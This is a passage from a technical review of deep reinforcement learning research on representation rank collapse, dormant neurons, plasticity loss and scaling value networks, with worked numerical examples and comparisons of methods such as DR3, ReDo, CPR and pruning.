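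Four times as much data, covering a wider range of situations, did not prevent the collapse. Scores generally fell along with srank, and the collapse often began around when a network reached its best score. The same thing happened when Kumar and colleagues used offline soft actor-critic (SAC), which also trains a separate policy network, to control simulated robots.

In offline learning, the network may overestimate the value of actions that rarely appear in the data, which could have explained the poor scores. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested conservative Q-learning (CQL), which penalizes such estimates, but its srank and scores deteriorated in a similar way.

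In online learning, the collapse depended on the replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per step taken in the game. DQN normally makes one update every four steps. With up to eight updates per step, srank fell sooner and scores were worse, even though a higher ratio should extract more from each step, which is useful when steps are slow or expensive to collect. Because more updates bring any effect of training forward, Kumar and colleagues also compared networks after equal numbers of updates. Higher replay ratios still gave lower srank in four of the five games.

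Srank did not collapse in every experiment. When SAC learned online to control three of the simpler simulated robots, srank rose at high replay ratios and performance was good. Srank fell only for Ant, a more complex four-legged robot. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DQN's srank on a simplified version of the game Breakout rose from about 107 to 119 out of 128 over roughly 40 million steps.

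A low srank might be harmless if the remaining directions were the ones the network needed. Kumar and colleagues tested this in a maze of 256 cells, small enough to calculate the optimal values exactly. At different points in training, they found the linear combination of the network's features that came closest to those values. As srank collapsed, even the best combination became worse, until the features could no longer represent the optimal values. In another version of the maze, each cell had its own input, which made cells easier to tell apart. There srank fell by only about five, and the fit improved during training.

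### Is bootstrapping the cause?

Value networks differ from ordinary classifiers in several ways. Their policy changes as they learn, the data can change with it, and their early training may leave them in a poor state for later learning. Kumar and colleagues removed these factors in separate experiments:

| Training | Bootstrapped targets | What happened to srank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network started afresh at each round of new targets (maze) | yes | collapsed |
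| Values of one fixed policy (maze and Atari) | yes | collapsed |
| Observed returns (Atari) | no | rose, then levelled off |
| Exact values of a changing policy (maze) | no | no significant fall |
| Exact values of the best policy (maze) | no | no collapse |

Starting afresh with a new network is the most surprising case, because that network has no damage from earlier training. It inherits only the targets, so they must be enough to carry the problem from one round to the next. The test with a changing policy also shows that moving targets alone do not cause a collapse, at least in this maze.

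Kumar and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping was central to the problem. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that the collapse did not occur without bootstrapping in the settings they tested. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) later found that bootstrapping alone could not explain the collapse.

### How repeated fitting removes detail

Kumar and colleagues offer two mathematical explanations, each based on a simplified network. One treats training as kernel regression, which fits a function to data while penalizing complicated functions. It builds on the analysis of a simpler process, self-distillation, in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020). Self-distillation repeatedly trains a new model of the same kind on the previous model's predictions.

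The targets can be split into independent patterns, or directions. In each round, fitting multiplies the strength of a pattern by

d / (c + d)

where d is larger for patterns that the model can represent easily, and c sets the strength of the penalty on complexity. If c is 1, a pattern with a d of 9 keeps 0.9 of its strength, and a pattern with a d of 1 keeps 0.5. With c held constant, repeated fitting has this effect:

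| Rounds | Easy pattern | Hard pattern | Hard as a share of easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 5% |

In self-distillation, each new model trains on the previous model's outputs, so a hard pattern fades gradually over several rounds. Mobahi and colleagues proved that this process progressively limits the number of patterns in the solution. A few rounds can help by removing noise, but too many also remove real detail, and eventually the solution collapses to zero.

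Bootstrapping resembles self-distillation, with two differences. It adds the real rewards to the targets in every round, and it passes values back from each state to the ones before it. If A stands for the shrinking caused by fitting, P for the movement between states and R for the rewards, a round of value learning is

new Q = A(R + γP × old Q)

Starting from zero, repeated rounds multiply the rewards by a growing sum, 1 + S + S² + …, where S = γPA, and then apply A once more. Kumar and colleagues proved that there is an infinite series of rounds along which the effective rank of this sum never rises, though it may rise temporarily in the rounds between. Under the stricter condition that S is positive semi-definite, the effective rank can't rise in any round.

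However, the fresh rewards keep the weaker directions from fading away relative to the stronger ones. Suppose S multiplies one direction by 0.9 and another by 0.5. After five rounds, the sums are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 = 4.10 and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 1.94, so the weaker direction is still 47% as strong as the other. In the long run, the sums approach 10 and 2, so the ratio levels off at 20%. In self-distillation, the ratio would keep falling towards zero.

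Correct learning also causes some of this decline. If c is zero, fitting shrinks nothing and the process converges to the correct values, but the effective rank of the sum can still fall because rewards spreading back through the game strengthen some patterns more than others. So the theorem shows that repeated rounds make the directions less equal, but not that the network must lose something it needs.

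### Why large singular values grow faster

The other explanation uses a deep linear network, which has several layers but no activation functions. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training several matrices together changes the network differently from training one.

Suppose three layers produce the features, and each multiplies a certain direction by the same number, w. The direction's singular value is then w³, so a direction with a w of 1 has a singular value of 1, and one with a w of 0.5 has a singular value of 0.125. The slope of the loss for a weight in one layer is proportional to the product of the weights in the other two layers, which is 1 × 1 = 1 for the first direction and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second. If increasing either singular value would reduce the loss at the same rate, a small training step might raise w from 1 to 1.1 in the stronger direction, but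 only from 0.5 to 0.525 in the weaker one. The singular values become 1.331 and 0.145, and their ratio grows from 8 to 9.2.

Kumar and colleagues' general formula gives the same result for any number of feature layers above two. With exactly two, each singular value grows in proportion to its size, so an equal push leaves the ratio between large and small values unchanged. In a real DQN trained on the Atari game Seaquest, the largest singular values of the features grew far faster than the small ones.

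Ordinary supervised learning has this tendency too, and there it often helps, because it favours simple solutions. The difference with bootstrapping is that the drop can compound. To show this, Kumar and colleagues assume that each round of training ends at the minimum of

squared error + λ × srank

where λ is the strength of the preference for low rank. Imagine a round with no reward in which every state leads back to itself, and ignore the discount. The targets are then the network's own previous values. Keeping the old weights gives an error of zero, but a network with fewer directions may do better overall. If λ is 0.5 and removing one direction raises the squared error by 0.1, removing it lowers the total by 0.4. The next targets come from the reduced network, so they contain no trace of the missing direction, and the process can repeat.

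In a real game, rewards and movement between states can add directions back. Kumar and colleagues derive an upper limit on srank after k rounds. The limit is the starting srank plus everything that rewards and movement could have added, minus a term for each round that grows with the remaining error. Close to the correct solution, new targets are almost the same as the old values, so the added part becomes zero and srank can't rise. A network could therefore lose directions as it approaches that solution. But the guaranteed fall also shrinks to zero as the network fits its targets better, so the theorem doesn't imply that much capacity is lost there.

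### What the proofs leave open

The theorem about kernel regression assumes that S is a normal matrix, so its singular values equal the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Movement between states in a game often breaks this condition. For other matrices, Kumar and colleagues get a similar result with a version of srank based on eigenvalues. When they measured both versions on the features of real networks, the two changed in almost the same way. They could not measure S because it exists only in the simplified model.

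A more basic limitation is that kernel regression never changes its features. The theorem is about the matrix that turns rewards into values, whereas the experiments measured learned features. Deep linear networks learn features, but they have no ReLUs, and the proof assumes that neighbouring feature layers have matching singular values.

The proofs also assume that gradient descent prefers low rank. Gradient descent doesn't contain an srank penalty, and Kumar and colleagues say the true form of its preference is unknown. They also assume that the network can represent every new set of targets exactly. The proofs therefore show how collapse could happen, but they don't establish that a real DQN network collapses for these reasons, or how far it collapses.

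Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show theoretically, in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, that bootstrapping can also build useful features in ReLU networks. They study a specially constructed family of tasks with a fixed number of stages and a separate two-layer network for each stage. They prove that the network for an earlier stage can learn useful features from targets provided by a later stage's network, even if the later network is inaccurate and the earlier stage has no reward of its own. Updating the features and output weights together also gives better predictions than updating the output weights alone. Each update in their analysis uses newly collected data, while the collapse on Atari was worst when networks reused old data many times. Together, these results suggest that the harm from bootstrapping depends on how long it continues and what data it uses.

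### Penalizing unequal singular values

If the collapse causes poor performance, preventing it should help. Srank is a whole number that changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly. Kumar and colleagues instead added a small multiple of this penalty to the loss:

σ_max² − σ_min²

The penalty is zero when all the singular values are equal and large when one dominates. For the values 90, 8, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 90² − 0.2², or about 8,100. The penalty usually raised srank on Atari, and in the maze srank declined gradually and then levelled off, much as in supervised learning.

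In offline training on the 5% dataset, the penalty improved DQN's scores in all 16 games tested, by a median of 74.5%. DQN performs poorly on small fixed datasets, so it had a lot of room to improve. CQL, which is much better suited to offline learning, improved in 11 of the 16 games, with a median gain of 14.1%.

In online training with the penalty, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, gained a median of 20.6% with four updates per step, but ordinary DQN lost 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty "only addresses a symptom".

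The gains also don't prove that having more directions helped. In the example above, reducing the largest singular value from 90 to 89 lowers the penalty by 179, while raising the smallest from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers it by only 0.05. The penalty therefore works mostly by limiting the size of the strongest direction, which could itself stabilize training.

### Similar features on both sides of an update

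A year later, much of the same team proposed a different explanation in *DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021). Each bootstrapped update connects the current state and action with the next state and action, which are used to calculate the target. The team measured the dot product of the feature vectors for these two pairs, which is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. They call its growth during training feature co-adaptation.

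They trained networks offline on 1% of the recorded moves from two Atari games, with four kinds of target:

| Target | Bootstrapped | Next action in the target | Dot products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed returns | no | none | low and stable |
| Offline SARSA | yes | the one recorded in the data | fairly low and stable |
| TD-learning | yes | drawn from the policy that produced the data | kept rising |
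| Q-learning | yes | the one with the highest estimated value | kept rising |

Offline SARSA and TD-learning both use bootstrapping to estimate the same values, and differ only in that TD-learning can use plausible actions that don't appear in the data. *DR3* therefore attributes co-adaptation to bootstrapping from actions the network never trains on, rather than to bootstrapping alone. The earlier experiments couldn't separate these explanations because their bootstrapped targets could also use such actions. The new comparison doesn't show directly that offline SARSA would prevent rank collapse, because it measured dot products instead of srank.

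The average value estimates levelled off while the dot products kept rising, so the problem wasn't simply that values grew without limit. The training loss also stayed small as networks that started from a good solution got worse. On the game Asterix, a CQL network's score fell from about 5,000 to about 2,000 with further training.

Large dot products can make learning unstable even in a network with one weight, w. Suppose its feature is 1 in the current state and 2 in the next, so the current value is w. With no reward and a discount γ of 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. If w is positive, the target is higher than the estimate, so each update raises w, which raises the target again. *DR3* proves that learning with fixed features can't converge when the dot products across updates add up to at least 1/γ times the sum of the squared lengths of the current features. In this example, the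 dot product is 2 and the limit is about 1.01.

### Why training might favour similar features

A large network can usually fit its targets with many different settings of its weights. Random noise in gradient descent moves the weights around among these solutions, and earlier work on supervised learning showed that they settle where a certain quantity, called an implicit regularizer, is stationary. *DR3* derives the corresponding quantity for value learning. For the weights of the last layer, and with a simple assumption about the noise, it is the sum over all updates of

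‖φ‖² − γ φ · φ′

where φ is the feature vector of the current state and action, and φ′ is that of the next. Supervised learning has only the first term, which favours short feature vectors. Bootstrapping adds the second, which makes large dot products favourable.

Because of the first term, it matters whether the data contain the next action. Suppose the features are single numbers, both equal to 1, and γ is 0.99. If the next action never appears in the data as a current action, the formula gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Raising φ′ to 10 lowers this to 1 − 9.9 = −8.9, so larger features for the unseen action look like an improvement. If the data contain both actions and each follows the other, the sum is φ² + φ′² − 2 × 0.99 × φφ′, and raising φ′ to 10 increases it from 0.02 to 81.2. The actual derivation holds φ′ fixed when it calculates slopes, so these numbers illustrate the tendency but don't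 predict how φ′ would change in training.

The theory assumes a particular form for the noise, and nobody knows the exact form in real training. It does apply to networks that are nonlinear in their weights. The kernel model can't capture this effect because its features are fixed, which makes the regularizer the same for every solution.

In a maze experiment, refreshing the target network every 10 updates instead of every 5 lowered the dot products, but refreshing it much less often, such as every 200 or 500 updates, made them rise rapidly. The rise is surprising because a slower target network might be expected to reduce co-adaptation by making the two sides of the update change less closely together. *DR3* does not explain it.

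### What the DR3 penalty achieved

The remedy, also called DR3, adds the unwanted dot products to the loss:

c₀ × the sum of φ · φ′ over all updates

where c₀ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows normalized scores averaged over the whole of training on 17 Atari games, so a method that does well early and then deteriorates scores lower. REM is an offline method that combines several value estimates.

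| Data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random 1% of the record | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10%, from weaker play | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

DR3 also helped on tasks where a simulated four-legged robot must learn to get through a maze from recorded data alone. After 3 million updates, three times the usual number, CQL almost never succeeded in the largest maze with either of its two datasets. With DR3, it scored about 26 and 28 out of 100, averaged over three runs. In the medium-sized maze, DR3 raised CQL's score from 16 to 71 with one dataset and from 48 to 62 with the other.

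DR3's median improvement over CQL on Atari was 31.5%, compared with 14.1% for the earlier penalty on singular values. The 14.1% comes from previously published results, not a new side-by-side test. DR3 slows deterioration but doesn't always stop it. In the Asterix experiment that began from a good solution, the score fell from 5,000 to about 4,300, and scores in other games also dropped from their peaks. The theory and experiments cover only offline learning.

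The DR3 penalty doesn't directly reward a higher rank, since shrinking all the features equally would lower the dot products without changing srank. Yet srank generally stopped collapsing in DQN and CQL networks trained with the penalty. This suggests the collapse and the rising dot products are related, though it doesn't show which causes the other.

With REM, srank stayed high, but the dot products still rose. Adding DR3 to REM lowered srank and improved the scores. *DR3* reconciles this with the earlier findings by arguing that an extremely low rank is harmful but a high rank doesn't guarantee useful features. Even a collapsed network can keep improving. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found this in a simulated running robot whose value network had more than three quarters of its neurons dormant.

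## Do low rank and inactive neurons explain poor performance in reinforcement learning?

In many value networks whose scores get worse, srank falls and inactive neurons become more common. Either change could cause the poor scores, or both could be by-products of something else. The best way to find out is to change one deliberately and see whether the scores also change.

### Dormant neurons

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each neuron a score for how active it is compared with the rest of its layer:

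score = the neuron's average absolute output / the average of that figure over the layer

A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. In this layer of four neurons, the layer's average is 3:

| Neuron | Average output | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1.33 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.07 |

With τ at 0.1, neuron D is dormant. With τ at 0, none of the neurons is dormant, because each would have to output zero on every input to count. (Sokar and colleagues write that a layer's scores add up to 1, but by their formula they average 1.) The score is relative, so a neuron can become dormant without changing. If A's average output rose to 80, the layer's average would be 21.5, and C's score would drop to 0.08, below the 0.1 threshold.

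Sokar and colleagues first measured the share of neurons with a score of zero in DQN networks. This share rose steadily as the networks learned to play Atari games. It rose faster at higher replay ratios, which also led to worse game scores.

To look for a cause, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 images. The number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed but jumped each time they reshuffled the labels during training. They then tried offline reinforcement learning, where the data never change. Dormant neurons still accumulated with bootstrapped targets but became fewer when the network learned fixed random targets. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing data. In Kumar and colleagues' maze, changing targets alone had not lowered srank, so low srank and dormant neurons may have partly different causes.

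Once dormant, neurons mostly stayed dormant, and deleting them during training left the scores unchanged, so they were contributing nothing. But this doesn't show that dormancy is harmless, because the network lost the use of those neurons whether they were deleted or left in place.

Sokar and colleagues also trained a network with many dormant neurons to copy the outputs of a better one. The network with dormant neurons got worse during training, while one that started from random weights kept improving. The first network had clearly lost some ability to learn, but its other weights also differed from those of the fresh network, so the dormant neurons may not have been the cause.

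### Recycling dormant neurons

Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, tests the causal claim more directly. At regular intervals during training, it does the following:

1. Calculate every neuron's score and pick out those at or below τ, usually 0.1.
2. Give these neurons new random incoming weights, drawn in the same way as at the start of training.
3. Set their outgoing weights to zero.

Recycling a completely dead neuron doesn't immediately change the network's output, because the neuron contributes nothing just before or just after, but it does allow the neuron to learn. A dead ReLU neuron has no gradient, but a recycled one is usually active on some inputs, so gradient descent can adjust its outgoing weights, and then its incoming ones.

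The main test covered 17 Atari games, with five runs of each. Ordinary DQN did much worse when Sokar and colleagues raised the replay ratio from the usual 0.25 to 1 or 2, while DQN with ReDo benefited from the extra updates. These runs lasted 10 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. ReDo also helped with a larger network and with a more data-efficient learning method. At a replay ratio of 1, it beat weight decay and periodically resetting a whole layer. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced dormancy and raised scores, but less than ReDo did.

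To test whether these gains came from disturbing the network in general, Sokar and colleagues instead recycled neurons chosen at random, or the most active ones. Performance collapsed in both cases. This is good evidence that recycling inactive neurons helps DQN at high replay ratios, but it doesn't show how much inactive neurons contribute to poor performance in other settings.

### When rank predicts the score

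*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, by Gulcehre and colleagues, tested whether low srank explains low scores. They trained networks offline on Atari games, a set of small test problems and a harder task that requires memory. On Atari, srank and scores rose together when they used one algorithm, small batches of data and a few learning rates. With a wider range of models and settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed.

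The relationship between srank and performance depended most on the activation function. Gulcehre and colleagues trained DQN on two games with 256 combinations of settings. Among ReLU networks, those with srank above the median had higher normalized scores than those below it, by 0.09 on Asterix and 1.15 on Gravitar. Among tanh networks, the differences were only 0.01 and 0.19.

Many settings alter srank, which makes it hard to interpret. On Asterix, switching from ReLU to tanh raised it by about 67, while cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered it by about 54. Srank also changes over time, and Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in ReLU networks:

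1. Srank collapses within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the network learns simple behaviour. This early collapse does no harm.
2. Srank rises and then usually levels off, as the network learns behaviour that earns high scores.
3. In some runs, srank collapses again, and the score often falls with it.

A low srank can therefore mean that a network has barely started learning or that it has deteriorated. When Gulcehre and colleagues trained networks with 12 learning rates for 20 million updates, srank was low at the lowest rates, where networks were still in the first phase, and at the highest rates, where they had reached the third.

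The second collapse coincided with many dead neurons. A dead neuron always outputs zero, so it adds no direction to the features, and srank can't exceed the number of live neurons. If 450 of 512 neurons are dead, srank is at most 62. Gulcehre and colleagues believe that the dead neurons cause both the low srank and the poor scores in the third phase, but they didn't test this by reviving the neurons.

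In other experiments, srank and scores came apart:

- An extra training objective called CURL, which compares altered versions of the same image, prevented the collapse when given a large weight, but it also lowered scores.
- Networks trained to imitate the recorded player had much higher srank than DQN and lower scores.
- When Gulcehre and colleagues copied a partly trained DQN network and trained the copy on moves chosen by the frozen original, the copy's srank stayed level while its score collapsed. With observed returns as targets, srank rose and the score still fell.

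If every neuron in the last hidden layer is dead, the network assigns the same values to every situation, so it can't play well. In less extreme cases, a higher srank doesn't reliably mean better play.

### Losing plasticity without losing neurons

A network with active neurons and varied features can still have trouble learning. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) described how networks become worse at fitting new targets as training goes on, a problem known as loss of plasticity. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that loss of plasticity is closely connected to changes in the curvature of the loss function, and that it often happens without neurons getting stuck at zero.

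ReLU neurons can also get stuck active for every input, which makes them linear. A whole layer of such neurons would add nothing that the next layer couldn't compute by itself, yet none of them would count as dormant. Growing weights are another possible problem, because a training step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

In 2024 Lyle and colleagues argued that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so fixing one may not be enough. They combined a penalty on large weights with layer normalization. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this combination as highly effective.

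Prakash and colleagues argue that the different causes share a mechanism. They trained a network on a long series of image tasks and measured the curvature of the loss at the start of each. At task 50 the loss was curved in many directions, but by task 300 it was curved in only a few, and gradient descent no longer worked well. Remedies designed for apparently different problems all prevented this. The paper's own remedy penalizes large weights and keeps the rank of the features high, and it matched or beat existing methods. Because it does two things at once, its success doesn't show that higher rank helps by itself.

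The training data can also slow learning. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) considers a network that has fitted all its past games as well as it can when a new game is added to the replay buffer. The old games no longer contribute to the gradient, so only the new one changes the weights. If the buffer now holds k games, the new one makes up 1/k of the data, so the gradient is 1/k as large as it would be for the new game alone. This simplified case leaves out changing targets, which also affect the gradient. The paper's remedy is to sample recent moves from the buffer more often than old ones. It reports that this improved several learning methods on Atari games and simulated robots, although it neither resets neurons nor acts on rank directly.

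### Gradients instead of activations

A neuron with low output might still be learning. In 2025 Jiashun Liu and colleagues argued that activation scores become less informative in more complex networks. Their method, ReGraMa, resets neurons whose weights have small gradients rather than those with low activation scores. Both approaches reset dead ReLU neurons, which have no gradient, so they differ only on neurons that are still sometimes active.

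Qiu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, compared the two measures in simulated drones that provide mobile coverage after a disaster. Three drones share one policy network, and the task changes eight times during training. In the network's first layer, about 45% of the neurons were dormant by their outputs, but only about 17% had small gradients. Their method, PRIME, resets a neuron only if it meets both conditions:

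| Method | Effective rank | Dormant neurons | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No resets | 8–10 | 40–45% | 58.1 |
| Resets based on outputs alone | 5–6 | 15–30% | 39.4 |
| PRIME | 7–8 | 10–20% | 72.6 |

The network with the highest rank also had the most dormant neurons, and its score was neither the best nor the worst. Qiu and colleagues suggest that noisy activity in the dormant neurons raised the rank. Rank and dormancy therefore can't be treated as measures of the same property.

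The dormancy figures depend on a loose threshold of 0.5, five times the one Sokar and colleagues used for ReDo. A neuron counts as dormant at that threshold if it is no more than half as active as its layer's average. If average outputs followed an exponential distribution, a common pattern with many small values and a few large ones, 39% of neurons would count as dormant even in a healthy network. The loose threshold also seems to explain why resets based on outputs alone did poorly. With a threshold of 0.05, these resets scored about 69, well above the network without resets.

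When the task never changed, the network without resets had the best score even though 40 to 45% of its neurons were dormant. It scored 83.4, compared with 78.4 for PRIME. The main comparison used only two runs, and each hidden layer had just 32 neurons.

### Dead neurons caused by the inputs

Neurons can also die because of the inputs their layer receives. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Norton studied networks whose encoder (the first layers) kept its random starting weights. Of the 64 neurons in the first trained layer, 1 to 11 were live after training on Pong, 19 to 26 on Breakout and about 42 on Space Invaders. Norton concluded that the number of live neurons increases with the complexity of the game.

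Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, withdrew that conclusion in November. The new explanation is based on the offset of a layer's inputs:

offset = distance of the average input from zero / spread of the inputs around that average

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each between 9 and 11, with weights −1 and 0.5. The weighted sum is −5 on average and never rises above −3.5, so the ReLU always outputs zero and the neuron can't learn. Subtracting the average, 10, from each input puts the inputs between −1 and 1. The sum then ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, so the neuron is active on some inputs.

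Most of the Pong screen is a bright background that doesn't change, so its pixels have an offset of about 25, compared with 3.3 for Breakout and 1.6 for Space Invaders. A random encoder passes the offset on roughly unchanged, so the first trained layer in Pong receives inputs that are far from zero and vary little.

Norton trained networks from six random encoders on the ordinary screens, then again after subtracting the game's average screen from every image. The same networks with trainable encoders provide a comparison:

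| Encoder and screens | Pong: live neurons | Pong: steps to score 18 | Breakout: live neurons | Breakout: average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen, ordinary | 3–6 | not reached in 50 million | 9–26 | 15–27 |
| Frozen, average subtracted | 59–63 | 3.3–4.6 million | 30–37 | 21–24 |
| Trained, ordinary | 63–64 | 2.8–4.6 million | 43–55 | 219–241 |

In Pong, subtracting the average screen made nearly all the neurons active and learning about as fast as with a trained encoder. The game was the same with and without the subtraction, so the number of active neurons can't be a measure of its complexity. Norton got similar numbers of active neurons by leaving the screens unchanged and adding constants to the encoder's output. Between 56 and 63 neurons stayed active when the constants lowered the offset, but only 2 or 3 did when they raised it.

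In Breakout, subtracting the average also kept more neurons active. The networks reached a score of 10 sooner, but their average scores didn't clearly improve and stayed far below those of networks with trained encoders.

Norton also kept more neurons alive without changing the offset, by dividing the first trained layer's learning rate by 49. Large training steps can kill neurons, especially in a layer with 3,136 inputs, where many small weight changes can add up. In Breakout, 36 to 46 neurons stayed alive with the lower learning rate, but scores were lower. The lower rate may itself have slowed learning, so this doesn't prove that the extra neurons were useless. The Pong result also doesn't prove that live neurons made learning faster, because a large offset might slow learning in other ways.

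Networks with few live neurons could also play well. In Norton's earlier experiments, Pong networks with 3 to 8 live neurons reached expert level after 100 to 200 million steps.

The evidence comes from small networks and three games, mostly with one run for each encoder and setting. Changing the offset usually also changed the size of the inputs. The explanation may matter less when the encoder is trained, because training lowered the offset of Norton's encoders within about 1.5 million steps. In Pong, the number of live neurons first fell to between 16 and 23, then rose to 63 or 64. Dead neurons can therefore recover when earlier layers change their inputs, although the dormant neurons in Sokar and colleagues' DQN networks mostly stayed dormant.

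### Resetting neurons gradually

Full resets can cause problems of their own, because they replace weights suddenly. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, instead move each neuron part of the way towards fresh random weights. Their method, CPR, changes an incoming weight w to

(1 − r)w + r × (a new random value)

and multiplies the outgoing weights by 1 − r. If r is 0.1, w is 2 and the new random value is 0.5, the weight becomes 1.85. A neuron whose gradients are at or below its layer's average gets the largest r. At 10% above the average, r is about a third as large, and at 20% above, less than a tenth.

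McCutcheon and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot for 400 million steps and changed the friction of the ground every 20 million. They counted a collapse when the score fell at least 8,000 points below an earlier peak and stayed there for at least 4 million steps. CPR was the only method without a collapse in any of its 15 runs. This result depends partly on the definition, since ReDo and ReGraMa also had no collapses when the required fall was 10,000 points. When it was 4,000, more than 40% of runs collapsed with ordinary training and with each of the full-reset methods, but no CPR runs did.

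Continual backpropagation, one of the full-reset methods, kept the share of dormant neurons almost as steady as CPR did, yet some of its runs collapsed. On a series of simplified Atari games, it finished with an average score of 5.8, compared with 11.5 for ReDo and 52.3 for CPR. Preventing dormancy is therefore not enough to keep learning stable, and the way a method revives neurons can also matter.

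### Causes and symptoms

ReDo provides the strongest evidence that inactive neurons cause poor performance. Recycling them improved DQN's performance at high replay ratios, while recycling the same number of other neurons harmed it. Norton's Pong experiment supports a different claim, that a layer's inputs can both kill neurons and slow learning. In that experiment, the dead neurons could be a result of the large offset rather than the cause of the slow learning.

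The evidence that low srank causes poor performance is weaker. The penalties that Kumar and colleagues tested often raised both srank and scores, but they also limited the size of the features. CURL raised srank but made scores worse, and adding DR3 to REM improved scores while lowering srank. Srank is more useful as a warning sign than as something to maximize, unless it falls so low that the network can barely tell situations apart.

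## Can reinforcement learning agents make use of larger networks?

Agents (systems that learn to act) can benefit from larger networks, but usually only when something else about the network or its training changes too. Widening a standard value network without other changes often lowers the agent's score, so extra size does not reliably make up for the part of a network that goes unused.

### Deleting weights as the agent learns

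One such change is to remove most of the weights during training. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, tried this on DQN and Rainbow with a 15-layer ResNet. They widened its convolutional layers, then gradually deleted the smallest weights on this schedule:

sparsity = final sparsity × (1 − (1 − p)³)

where p is the share of the pruning period that has passed. The period starts 20% of the way through training and ends at 80%. With a final sparsity of 95%, the network has lost 55% of its weights by the time training is 35% complete, and 83% by the halfway point. Most deletions therefore happen early, which gives the surviving weights a long time to adjust.

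On 15 Atari games, DQN with a network three times as wide scored 33% higher with 90% or 95% of its weights pruned than with none pruned. With 99% pruned, it scored about the same as with none pruned. Without pruning, both DQN and Rainbow got worse as their networks got wider, but with 95% of the weights pruned, they improved. The wider, pruned networks beat the original unpruned ones by close to 60% for DQN and 50% for Rainbow.

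The pruned networks were wider than the original but had fewer weights. Tripling the channels multiplies the weights between two convolutional layers by nine, because each layer has three times as many inputs and outputs. Keeping 5% of those weights leaves 45% of the original number.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested whether different training settings would let wide, unpruned networks match pruned ones. Dividing the learning rate by the width factor improved the unpruned networks, but they still scored lower than the pruned ones. Changing the batch size didn't close the gap either.

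Pruning didn't help everywhere. DQN gained little from pruning when it used an older, smaller convolutional network, which already benefited from extra width. Agents limited to 100,000 steps of play gained nothing, although the same agents gained when trained for much longer. With soft actor-critic, pruning helped on two simulated robot tasks and made no real difference on three others.

In the four games the team examined closely, pruned networks had smaller weights, fewer dormant neurons and higher effective rank. Yet other methods that target these properties, including weight decay, periodic resets and ReDo, all scored lower than pruning at every width. When the team retrained only the connections that survived pruning, starting from their original values, the agent did worse than the unpruned one. Winning tickets in small image classifiers, by contrast, match the full network when retrained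 this way. In these agents, the weights that pruning deletes seem to be useful early in training.

### The connection after the image encoder

Mixtures of experts are another way to enlarge a network. Obando Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, replaced the layer before the output with a "soft" mixture, which gives every expert weighted averages of all the tokens. A token here is the set of numbers that the image encoder produces for one position on the screen. Going from one expert to eight raised Rainbow's score by 20%. Sending each token to a single expert instead also helped Rainbow, but adding more experts of this kind brought no further gains.

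Changing the loss function also raised scores. *Stop Regressing* (2024) trained the same kind of agent to predict probabilities for different ranges of value instead of a single number, and scores rose by about the same factor however many experts the network had.

Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, found that SoftMoE kept its gains with a single expert of suitable size, largely because the network still divided the encoder's output into tokens.

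Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the connection between the encoder and the first dense layer, in which every neuron receives every input. For a standard Atari screen, the ResNet encoder produces an 11-by-11 grid with 32 numbers at each position, or 3,872 in all. The usual design feeds all of them to 512 neurons, which takes 3,872 × 512 = 1,982,464 weights, most of the network's total.

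Global average pooling shrinks this connection by averaging each of the 32 channels over the 121 positions. The dense layer then receives only 32 numbers and needs 32 × 512 = 16,384 weights. Averaging discards where on the screen a feature appeared, except for any positional information the encoder has already built into the features, so it isn't obvious that pooling should help.

Several tests point to this connection:

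- Sokar and Castro compared two enlarged networks with the same number of weights. One was four times as wide throughout, while the other had all its extra weights in the first dense layer. Their scores fell by almost the same amount.
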